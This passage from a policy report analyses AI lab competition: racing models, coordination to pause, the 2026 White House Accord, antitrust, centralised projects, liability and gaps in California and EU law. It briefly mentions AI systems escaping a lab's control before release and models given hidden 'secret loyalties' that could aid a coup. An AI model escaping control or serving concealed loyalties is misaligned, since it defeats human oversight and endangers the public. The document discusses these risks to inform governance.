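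Scientists rushed even though coming second was far from ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and that the contests were not winner-take-all. AI companies may expect a much larger reward for coming first, particularly if they believe AI will soon improve itself.

The study is good evidence that people spend less time on quality when they expect a rival, even if they are skilled and not reckless. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in AI, because biologists can redo a poor structure later and everyone can see from the archive's measures which ones are poor. Nobody has comparable measures for the safety of an AI model. The result for less competitive scientists also somewhat supports SSI's claim that insulation from commercial pressure protects its work.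 But those scientists had less reason to care about being first, and SSI's investors still have a strong reason to care.

Competition can also change which rules people are willing to break. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass, but pollution from cars that should have failed harms everyone else. Facilities with more competitors passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Where rules limited prices, new facilities used illegal leniency to win customers.

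Competition was not assigned at random, so other differences between crowded and quiet areas could explain part of the result. But facilities lost customers after failing them, which makes competition a more convincing explanation because it shows why an honest facility would suffer. The parallel with AI is closest for safeguards that customers dislike. A company that refuses fewer requests about hacking or biology may win users from a stricter rival, while other people bear the risk. However, a newcomer can also attract customers through price and quality.

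The emissions study may apply more directly to AI auditors than to AI developers. AI companies choose and pay their testers, as drivers do for emissions tests. The Future of Life Institute already warns that payments from developers limit the independence of some outside testing. Competition among a growing number of auditors could make that worse.

Research on ordinary companies sometimes finds the reverse. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Where there are competitors, customers who learn of misconduct can punish it by buying elsewhere.

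The two findings are compatible if competition pushes firms toward whatever customers reward. Drivers rewarded leniency, while customers of the misbehaving firms rewarded better conduct. If so, competition among AI developers should improve reliability and privacy, which customers notice, but put developers under pressure to weaken safeguards that mainly benefit other people, such as those against a worldwide catastrophe.

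A newcomer may not add to that pressure if it serves a different market. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds, in a model, that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to entry by specialising. AMI, for example, works on the physical world and might not compete with the incumbents' chatbots and coding tools. The finding is less reassuring about labs that aim at superintelligence, because a system that could do almost any intellectual work would compete in almost every market.

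## Whether a larger field of developers can agree to slow down

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that all want to stop might fail to do so.

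### Why firms might stop together but not alone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms keeps improving its technology until it chooses to stop for good. A firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has already built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. The danger depends on the most advanced technology in existence and ends only when both firms have stopped. A disaster wipes out both firms' profits.

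When the risk of disaster is low, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. For example, a step that permanently raises profits by 8% is worth taking if it carries a 3% chance of disaster. Once that chance passes about 8%, a firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers to the rival, whose work would still carry a risk of disaster.

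If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither will race past the point where it would stop if its rival did. At that point, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see it and have no reason to continue. That point depends only on the firms' own profits, so it may still be far more dangerous than the public would choose.

This reasoning works for any number of firms. If one of three stops, the other two see it, and each of them knows that the last firm would stop too. But the limit itself can move. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profits grow because better technology is worth more (at rate β) and because a lead brings a larger market share (γ measures how strongly). Two equal firms stop when the hazard reaches β + γ/2. Extending the formula to *N* equal firms gives

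hazard at which they stop = β + γ(1 − 1/*N*).

If β is 0.3 and γ is 1, two firms stop at a hazard of 0.80, three at 0.97 and five at 1.10. A firm in a crowded market has more customers to win from others, so it tolerates more danger. The extension depends on the uncertain assumption that a lead matters as much among five firms as between two.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Real companies can't see instantly that a rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives. During that delay, the firm that stopped first loses ground. The table uses the numbers from another of their examples. The paper gives no unit of time, so the table assumes it is a year. The hazard is 1 a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress cuts them by 25% a year. News of a stop takes a month on average, and the values are multiples of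 a firm's current annual profit.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm stops once it finds out | 9.6 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops once it finds out | 9.1 |
| Both firms race until there is a disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping second is worth about 0.5 more than stopping first, so each firm wants the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition. It doesn't last long here, because each firm loses about 0.6 for every month that both hold out. When news spreads quickly, the race overshoots its limit by roughly the time it takes one firm to notice that the other has stopped.

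If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes a Nash equilibrium, since a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. In this example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. The threshold is this high because racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year. If the danger were lower, firms would have to learn of a stop sooner for one of them to risk stopping first.

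### A rival that may never stop

Distrust is more harmful than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop.

Two willing firms can avoid this by stopping together at an agreed time, or by one stopping first and the other following. With faster news, the firm that stops first loses less. But faster news also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep racing briefly until it has proof that its rival stopped. The table applies the formulas to the same example.

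| Average time to notice a stop | Disaster is certain if trust is below |
|---|---|
| 2½ years | 8.0% |
| 1 year | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% |

When trust is 9%, two firms that each take 2½ years to notice that the other has stopped might stop together. If they take only one year, they always race. Improving monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach at first, until further improvement makes it easier.

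These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so great that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking. But a firm's willingness to try doesn't prevent the disaster if its rival is the type that never stops.

### What more developers would change

Fudenberg and Koh study delay and distrust only for two firms, so applying their results to a larger field is an inference. The most obvious problem is that every developer near the frontier has to be willing to stop. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing, the chance that all are willing falls to 81% with two rivals and 48% with seven.

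Confirming a joint stop also takes longer with more developers. If news that a rival has stopped takes a month on average to arrive, a firm with four rivals waits about two months on average to learn that all of them have stopped (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼). One lab that is hard to watch can make the wait much longer.

It would be very hard for outsiders to tell whether Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had stopped its research, because they have no papers or products to go by. Thinking Machines and Reflection release models, but a gap between releases doesn't prove that their research has stopped.

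Outsiders could instead monitor how much computing power a lab uses. SpaceX, which supplies Reflection's computing power, and Google, which supplies Ineffable's, could report a sudden drop in use. But both are also competitors, so a lab might reasonably refuse to let them certify that it had slowed down. Compute is also a poor measure of progress at a lab like Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train models with much less of it. If such a method worked, a lab could keep advancing with too few chips to attract inspection.

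New labs also have less reason to stop. In the model, a joint stop is attractive because each firm keeps its profits from the technology it has already built. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep very large revenues, while SSI, whose investors have paid for a system that doesn't exist yet, would keep nothing. A new lab would accept an agreement to slow down more easily than one to stop, although holding every lab to the same pace could make the incumbents' lead permanent.

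Not every lab has to join at the start. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, a lab far behind adds little risk until it passes the level at which the leaders stopped. The leaders could therefore pause for about as long as their lead over the nearest developer outside the agreement. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are about three months behind the frontier, while FutureSearch's median dates for the new labs to reach it are 2031 or later. On that evidence, Chinese developers limit the length of a pause much more than the new labs do. A secret breakthrough at one of the new labs would change this, and the leaders might not find out in time.

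### What one lab can achieve alone

If no agreement is possible, a worried lab can still slow down by itself. Gan estimates the effect using the model of three equal labs in which racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research, and the other two choose their best response.

| Share of compute for capability research at the restrained lab | Share at its two rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs used the restrained share |
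|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the pace the labs would choose if they acted as one to maximize their joint value. A lab that adopted this pace alone would give up nearly all its capability research and achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. This counts against the claim that slowing down alone is pointless, but few companies would give up that much research to achieve it.

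In a larger field, one lab's restraint is less likely to make its rivals slow down too. When one lab slows a little, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize for leading the market. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it may also gain more from a head start. Gan finds that rivals slow down in response only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. This always holds with two labs, but the prize must exceed 3 times that value with three labs, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times that value, so if a fourth lab joined and any one of the four slowed a little, the others would speed up.

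A voluntary promise by all the labs to keep to the common pace would not hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. New labs make an agreement harder to reach, but they also make it more useful. In the main version of Gan's model, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6% regardless of the number of labs. Without the rule, the chance rises with each additional lab up to the fourth.

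Even a rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would cut the risk from 75% to 47%. These figures all depend on the scenario's very high starting risk. If the starting risk is 25%, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%.

### The September agreement on pace

The companies came closest to a common position on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had published a plan for slowing down and that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

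Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could have slowed development of its own models at any time. The companies' proposals instead relied on collaboration and, to some extent, government regulation. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles. OpenAI did make one concession, saying it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work.

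Four companies are few enough for their leaders to agree on a position in a day. They managed this after years of feuding, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of coordination. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than agreeing on what that pace should be and how to check that companies keep to it.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

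Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. So companies that wanted to be seen as careful could stay out without an obvious penalty.

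The signatories promised internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By the end of | What each company will do |
|---|---|
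| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force, and try to convene a board committee to check compliance |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and the companies face no penalty for missing its deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows that Congress might later turn the steps into law.

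None of the eight new labs has joined. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists six companies at the December meeting, the same six that had signed in September. Nvidia's signature doesn't bind the new labs it has invested in. No Chinese developer has signed either, and in the same week Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

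The new labs' absence from the accord matters less than it might, because the accord sets no speed limit that they could undercut. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. It could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab in the model raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%. Without that response, the chance of catastrophe would fall further. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect among states, which may deploy riskier versions of a technology once it becomes safer.

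Outside auditors could still help prepare for a later agreement on speed. An auditor who already has access to a company's training records could confirm that it had stopped training, which would shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so rivals might not learn that a company had stopped and couldn't respond.

### Older arrangements

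Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members use it to develop and share safety practices and can warn each other about newly discovered dangers, but membership doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. All six were large or established companies, and a lab that keeps its methods secret would have to give up some secrecy to participate usefully.

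OpenAI made a bolder promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. A company that kept this promise would have almost no enmity, in the sense used in *Racing to the Precipice*, towards a careful rival.

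The promise in OpenAI's charter suits a field of two developers much better than a field of ten, because OpenAI's withdrawal would give the leading project more time only if no other developer was close behind. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful and how near it was to success. SSI, whose stated purpose is safety, seems to be the kind of lab the charter describes, but its secrecy would make both judgments almost impossible.

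### Antitrust limits

Companies that are willing to slow down may break the law if they agree to do so. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers could argue that a pact to delay better models leaves them paying for worse ones.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI and that this harmed paid subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit may fail, since companies can announce similar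 plans without having agreed on them. But it gives their lawyers a reason to discourage the clear mutual promises that an agreement to slow down needs.

A US waiver would solve only part of the problem. The companies also sell their models in Europe, which Constantin notes has no equivalent authority they could ask for a waiver.

Joint work on safety standards is legally safer than an agreement to slow down. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards work instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan thinks the law could distinguish a limit on research from an agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The lower legal risk of standards work may help explain why the accord covers audits and controls, which companies can discuss fairly openly, but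 not speed.

New labs complicate the legal position of an agreement to slow down. If the four largest companies agreed on a limit and pressed new labs to accept it, a new lab could say that the incumbents were protecting their market. An agreement that left new labs out would look less like an attempt to suppress competition, but it would restrain fewer of the developers that might cause harm.

### Sharing discoveries to keep laggards out

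A leader might instead offer its followers something in return for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps provide that technology and checks that these countries keep their promise.

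In the model, one state leads the other by some number of discoveries. Research brings useful discoveries at random, and one of them will eventually produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a large lasting advantage. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either state cheats, both go back to racing.

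Under the bargain, the follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to arrive first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. Whether they accept depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower thinks it can win and refuses. If the lead is three, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to share anything.

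The gap doesn't always have to be so precise. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader may keep sharing with a distant follower to stop it from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no gap works, because both states want to keep doing research.

Sharing technology with a follower can persuade it to stop racing in cases where offering it money would fail. If the follower takes money and stops racing, the gap grows until it is too far behind to threaten the leader, and the leader stops paying. A follower that foresees this refuses the money at the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

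Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even if the leader can't tell whether the follower is doing secret research. This happens when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are frequent or severe, because the follower then has little to gain from cheating. The first condition fails if AI companies are right that the decisive discoveries are a few years away.

The treaty's record gives the idea some support, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. But allies' security guarantees also persuaded some countries not to build them, and some studies find that receiving help with civilian nuclear technology makes a country more likely to seek a bomb.

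Applying the bargain to AI companies is again an inference, and the bargain suits some new labs better than others. Reflection and Thinking Machines want to offer customers models they can modify. An incumbent that gave them good older models could remove much of their reason to train large ones from scratch. Discovery Loop already expects to build on the leading companies' models at first. The bargain was modeled for two sides pursuing the same series of discoveries, each building on the last. It suits AMI and Ineffable poorly, because they think the incumbents' method is the wrong one and have little use for more of its results. SSI might find the incumbents' discoveries useful, but it would have to give up the only thing it was founded to do.

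Having more labs also makes such a deal harder. Each follower would be a different distance behind, so a leader might need a separate deal with each, and whatever it shared with one could leak to the rest. A rival leader could undercut these deals by refusing to share and racing ahead. If the deal were between companies, giving a competitor technology in exchange for its promise not to compete would also invite a separate antitrust case.

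Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and in the model the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. The result depends on publication being complete and immediate. A lab that published a few months late would keep a head start, and one that kept its best ideas private, as SSI does now, would have a reason to race again. The published findings would also reach foreign developers that had made no commitments.

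## Policies on who may enter and on what terms

Governments can act without waiting for AI companies to agree. They can reduce the number of developers, start a careful one of their own, require labs to share what they learn, or make unsafe releases more expensive. Whether to limit or help new labs depends on how one weighs the danger each may add against the value of having a variety of methods. If the new labs have little effect on the race, rules for the incumbents matter most.

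### Fewer developers

The simplest way to reduce the number of developers is to let them merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare, but only "in some environments". Dziuda suggested to the Harris School of Public Policy that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

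In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger of an AI race depends on the gap between the leader and its closest rival, so the effect of a merger depends on which companies merge. A merger of two leading companies would usually widen the gap. An incumbent's purchase of a distant new lab would hardly change it, and several new labs that pooled their money and staff might become a closer rival and narrow it. The mergers most useful for reducing the danger are therefore between the largest companies, which competition authorities have most reason to block.

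Some people expect or want a single project to develop AGI. *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". Such a project would leave new labs little room. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a centralised project could monopolise the chips needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban that training anywhere else.

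The best argument for a single Western AGI project is that it would end the race among Western companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that this benefit would be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and governments could instead use regulation to restrain several separate companies. A single project would also remove the rivals who now inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

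The project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The West could widen its lead by pooling its chips, which would give it time to pause when AI became most dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try harder to steal the project's models. A government that had set up a project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. The effect on security is just as uncertain, because thieves would have fewer organisations to attack but much more to gain from a successful theft.

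Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise and motive to expose each other's wrongdoing, and they have to sell their best models to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. Its leaders could also more easily give those models secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve particular people, which would make a coup easier. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but could later drop that requirement.

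*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that even a few projects would ease much of this worry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the United States leads a partnership between companies and several democratic governments. It argues that other countries would see this project as more legitimate than a purely American one, and that it would be more secure than a company but less secure than a national project.

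Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. That conclusion depends on its judgment that centralising would do little to keep AI under human control. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely and mainly caused by racing between companies could agree with Forethought about power and still want a single project.

A single project is also risky if it relies on one method, because nobody else will have an alternative ready if that method is flawed. But the project could fund several methods. In the earlier example, where two competing labs both chose the familiar method, a director in charge of both would assign one lab to each method and raise the chance of success from 50% to 65%. Real directors may prefer to back their favourite, however, and Letina's model predicts that mergers reduce the variety of methods.

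### A careful public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the same model, by contrast, additional private firms make the race more dangerous.

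One likely reason is that a company has less to fear from losing to a careful rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula that shows the effect, although Tan doesn't apply it to public projects. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize. A player's gain from deploying first, compared with letting its rival do so, is

gain = π*V* − *I* + *D*(π − πᵣ).

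Here *V* is the prize, *I* is the cost of deploying and *D* is what each player loses in a disaster, whoever causes it. The player's system is safe with probability π, and its rival's with probability πᵣ.

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, each player loses 150 in a disaster, and each system has a 50% chance of being safe. The last term is then zero, and the gain from going first is 40. If the rival is a public project whose system has a 90% chance of being safe, the last term is −60 and the gain becomes −20, so the company would do better to let the public project win.

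Tan is more concerned with the opposite case. A founder who thinks the rival's system has only a 30% chance of being safe gains 70 rather than 40 from going first. Tan calls the extra 30 a "saviour premium". This premium is another reason to worry about labs whose founders distrust everyone else's safety work.

A public project could calm the race only if companies believed it was safer than they were. It would also have to be close to the frontier, because otherwise a company that slowed down would lose to another company. Both conditions are hard to meet. A government could promise caution and then abandon it if China seemed to be catching up.

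The project would also need chips and researchers, and in the short run it would have to take them from existing developers. That would help if the project used them for safety work and the companies would have used them to move faster. If the project behaved like a private company, it would be one more competitor. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) hopes to be a careful developer without public money, but it is so secretive that rivals have little reason to trust that it is safer than they are.

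### Publishing every finding

Open research appeals both to people who want more variety and to people who fear the race. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately slows labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule, partly because no lab can get ahead.

Publication also changes how each lab weighs danger against delay. When three labs work separately, a lab that slows down bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only a third of the danger that an industry-wide slowdown would. If the labs share everything, one lab's slowdown delays all three by a third as much as an industry-wide slowdown would and removes a third as much danger, so each lab faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

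The table shows the two effects separately, for the version of the model in which racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The hurdle is the cut in hazard a lab requires to accept a month's delay.

| Three labs | Hurdle, per month | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with private findings | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Work separately, but a head start brings no advantage | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
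| Publish everything at once | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals, whose response the model doesn't cover. Even a short delay matters because, with Gan's numbers, a three-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%.

Thinking Machines and Reflection release the weights of their finished models, but these don't reveal everything the labs learned while training them. Open weights could still slow the race. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for them because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of deploying first.

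The main objection to publication is that criminals can read the findings too. A strict rule could also discourage new methods. Investors have put billions of dollars into SSI hoping it will discover something others don't have, and they would have less reason to invest if SSI had to share the discovery with Google the same day.

### Liability and sharing the prize

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to test longer. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a firm should pay. They set the firm's profit from a safe system to 1 and measure everything else in that unit. A safe system also gives consumers a benefit of *C*. An unsafe system does total damage of *D*, of which the firm pays *L*.

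If the chance that the system is unsafe is λ and the firm decides once, without testing, it deploys when (1 − λ) > λ*L*. Society gains from deployment when (1 − λ)(1 + *C*) > λ*D*. The two conditions agree when

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

Suppose a safe system earns the firm $1 billion and is worth $4 billion to consumers, while an accident would do $100 billion of damage. The right liability is 100/(1 + 4), or $20 billion. Both the firm and society then favour deployment if the chance of an accident is below about 4.8%. If the firm had to pay the full $100 billion, it would hold back any system with more than a 1% chance of an accident, because it would bear all the damage but receive only a fifth of the benefit.

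This rule works better on a rich incumbent than on a new lab. A liability of $20 billion is more than the combined funding of the six new labs whose totals are known. A lab that could lose only $1 billion before going bankrupt would deploy its system even if the chance of an accident were almost 50%. Governments could address this by requiring insurance, but the premiums would make it harder to start a lab, and insurers have little experience of such accidents to base premiums on.

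Liability set this way doesn't stop a race either. It makes the firms' joint interests match society's, but each firm may still deploy early to take market share from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike. They see a case for regulating risky systems directly if governments can't do enough of either.

Tan shows why the threat of a shared disaster may not deter anyone. In the example above, a company that deploys first expects to lose 35 (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 − 10). If it waits and its equally dangerous rival deploys, it expects to lose 75, so it deploys despite the expected loss. A worse disaster wouldn't change its decision, because the extra loss would be the same in both cases. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

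A penalty that only the deploying company pays does change the decision. If the company had to pay more than 80 whenever its system proved unsafe, the expected penalty would exceed the 40 it gains by going first. Tan's general rule is a liability of 2*D*, or 300 here. The company would then deploy only when the two players together stood to gain, which would require a prize of at least 320.

Since nobody could collect a fine after human extinction, Tan wants companies to post a deposit before deployment. A company would forfeit it by deploying without independent safety certification, even if no accident followed. Tan concedes that no company could post 2*D* when *D* is the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. A company that expected to dominate the world might consider even a very large deposit worth losing.

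Sharing the prize directly reduces that motive. In the example, the company would do better to wait if the loser received more than 40% of the prize. A share of about 47% would have the same effect as Tan's full liability rule, and an equal split would entirely remove the incentive to go first. The windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues studied is one way to share the prize.

If prize-sharing covered every developer, the guaranteed share for losers could give people a reason to start labs that had no chance of winning. The scheme would need a limit on who qualified, and that limit would probably favour incumbents.

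Tan's result also depends on a rival deploying an equally dangerous system if the company waits. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, labs slow down when the danger is great enough and slowing down would reduce it. Tan's argument is therefore strongest near the end of a race, when each company expects the other to deploy within weeks.

### What the law requires of a lab without a product

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers as soon as they start training a frontier model, even if they have nothing to sell. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $140 million, which several of the new labs could afford.

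The law's main duties, however, apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting any companies under the same control. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SSI could train one of the world's most capable systems with its investors' money and still be exempt from these duties, because investment does not count as revenue.

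The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for its rules on the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says these duties raise the minimum safety standard for all such companies together. But the duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point.

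The table shows how the two laws, as enacted, treat a lab whose model is above both compute thresholds.

| Situation of the lab | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Has released nothing and earns less than $500 million | Must report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | Largely exempt |
| Has released the model but earns less than $500 million | Must also publish a short report on the model | Full duties, if the model is on the European market |
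| Has released the model and earns more than $500 million | Must also publish a safety plan and assess risks from internal use | Full duties, if the model is on the European market |

Both laws therefore require the least of a lab that trains a powerful system without releasing it. This matters because the system could escape the lab's control or be stolen before any release.

Unusual technical routes create further gaps in the rules. Flapping Airplanes wants to train capable models on far less data. If its method also needed much less computing power, which the thresholds measure, its models could be dangerous and still fall below both thresholds. The European Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk anyway, based on what it can do. California's definition of a foundation model requires training on a broad data set, so it might not cover a system like Ineffable's, which learns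 from its own actions in simulations.

The US Congress was still considering bills on frontier AI in December 2026. A law that took effect only at release would not cover a lab like SSI, and one that exempted companies with little revenue would leave the same gap as California's law. Lawmakers could avoid both gaps by basing duties on how much a lab spends on training. Writing a safety plan costs very little compared with a $140 million training run, so such duties would be a small burden for a serious new lab and none for an ordinary start-up.

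### Lower barriers to entry

Competition authorities usually want to make entry easier. Choi and colleagues list reports on foundation models from authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan, and say that none systematically examined how competition affects safety. They suggest that the authorities may not consider safety part of their job, or may care more about helping their own countries keep up in the global race.

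Frazier proposes that governments help new labs by opening large public data sets, paying for shared research on problems such as alignment, and building public computing clusters like California's planned CalCompute. He also warns that vague rules can lock in the incumbents' methods, because courts and regulators tend to treat unfamiliar risks as worse than familiar ones. A developer might then avoid a safer design because it was new.

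That warning is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. A law requiring every lab to monitor its models' written reasoning could shut out AMI and Ineffable, whose systems may not reason in words. If the law instead required evidence of safe behaviour, each lab could choose its own method. Labs on unusual routes would still find that evidence harder to produce, since most existing safety tests are for language models.

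Public computing power would also let governments choose which kind of entry to encourage. Choi and colleagues recommend giving academic researchers more access to it, so that they can explore approaches that companies neglect. A government could offer the same access to new labs with unusual methods and require safety inspections in return. It would have to judge which methods were really different. A lab that had raised billions of dollars could also refuse the terms and buy its own chips.
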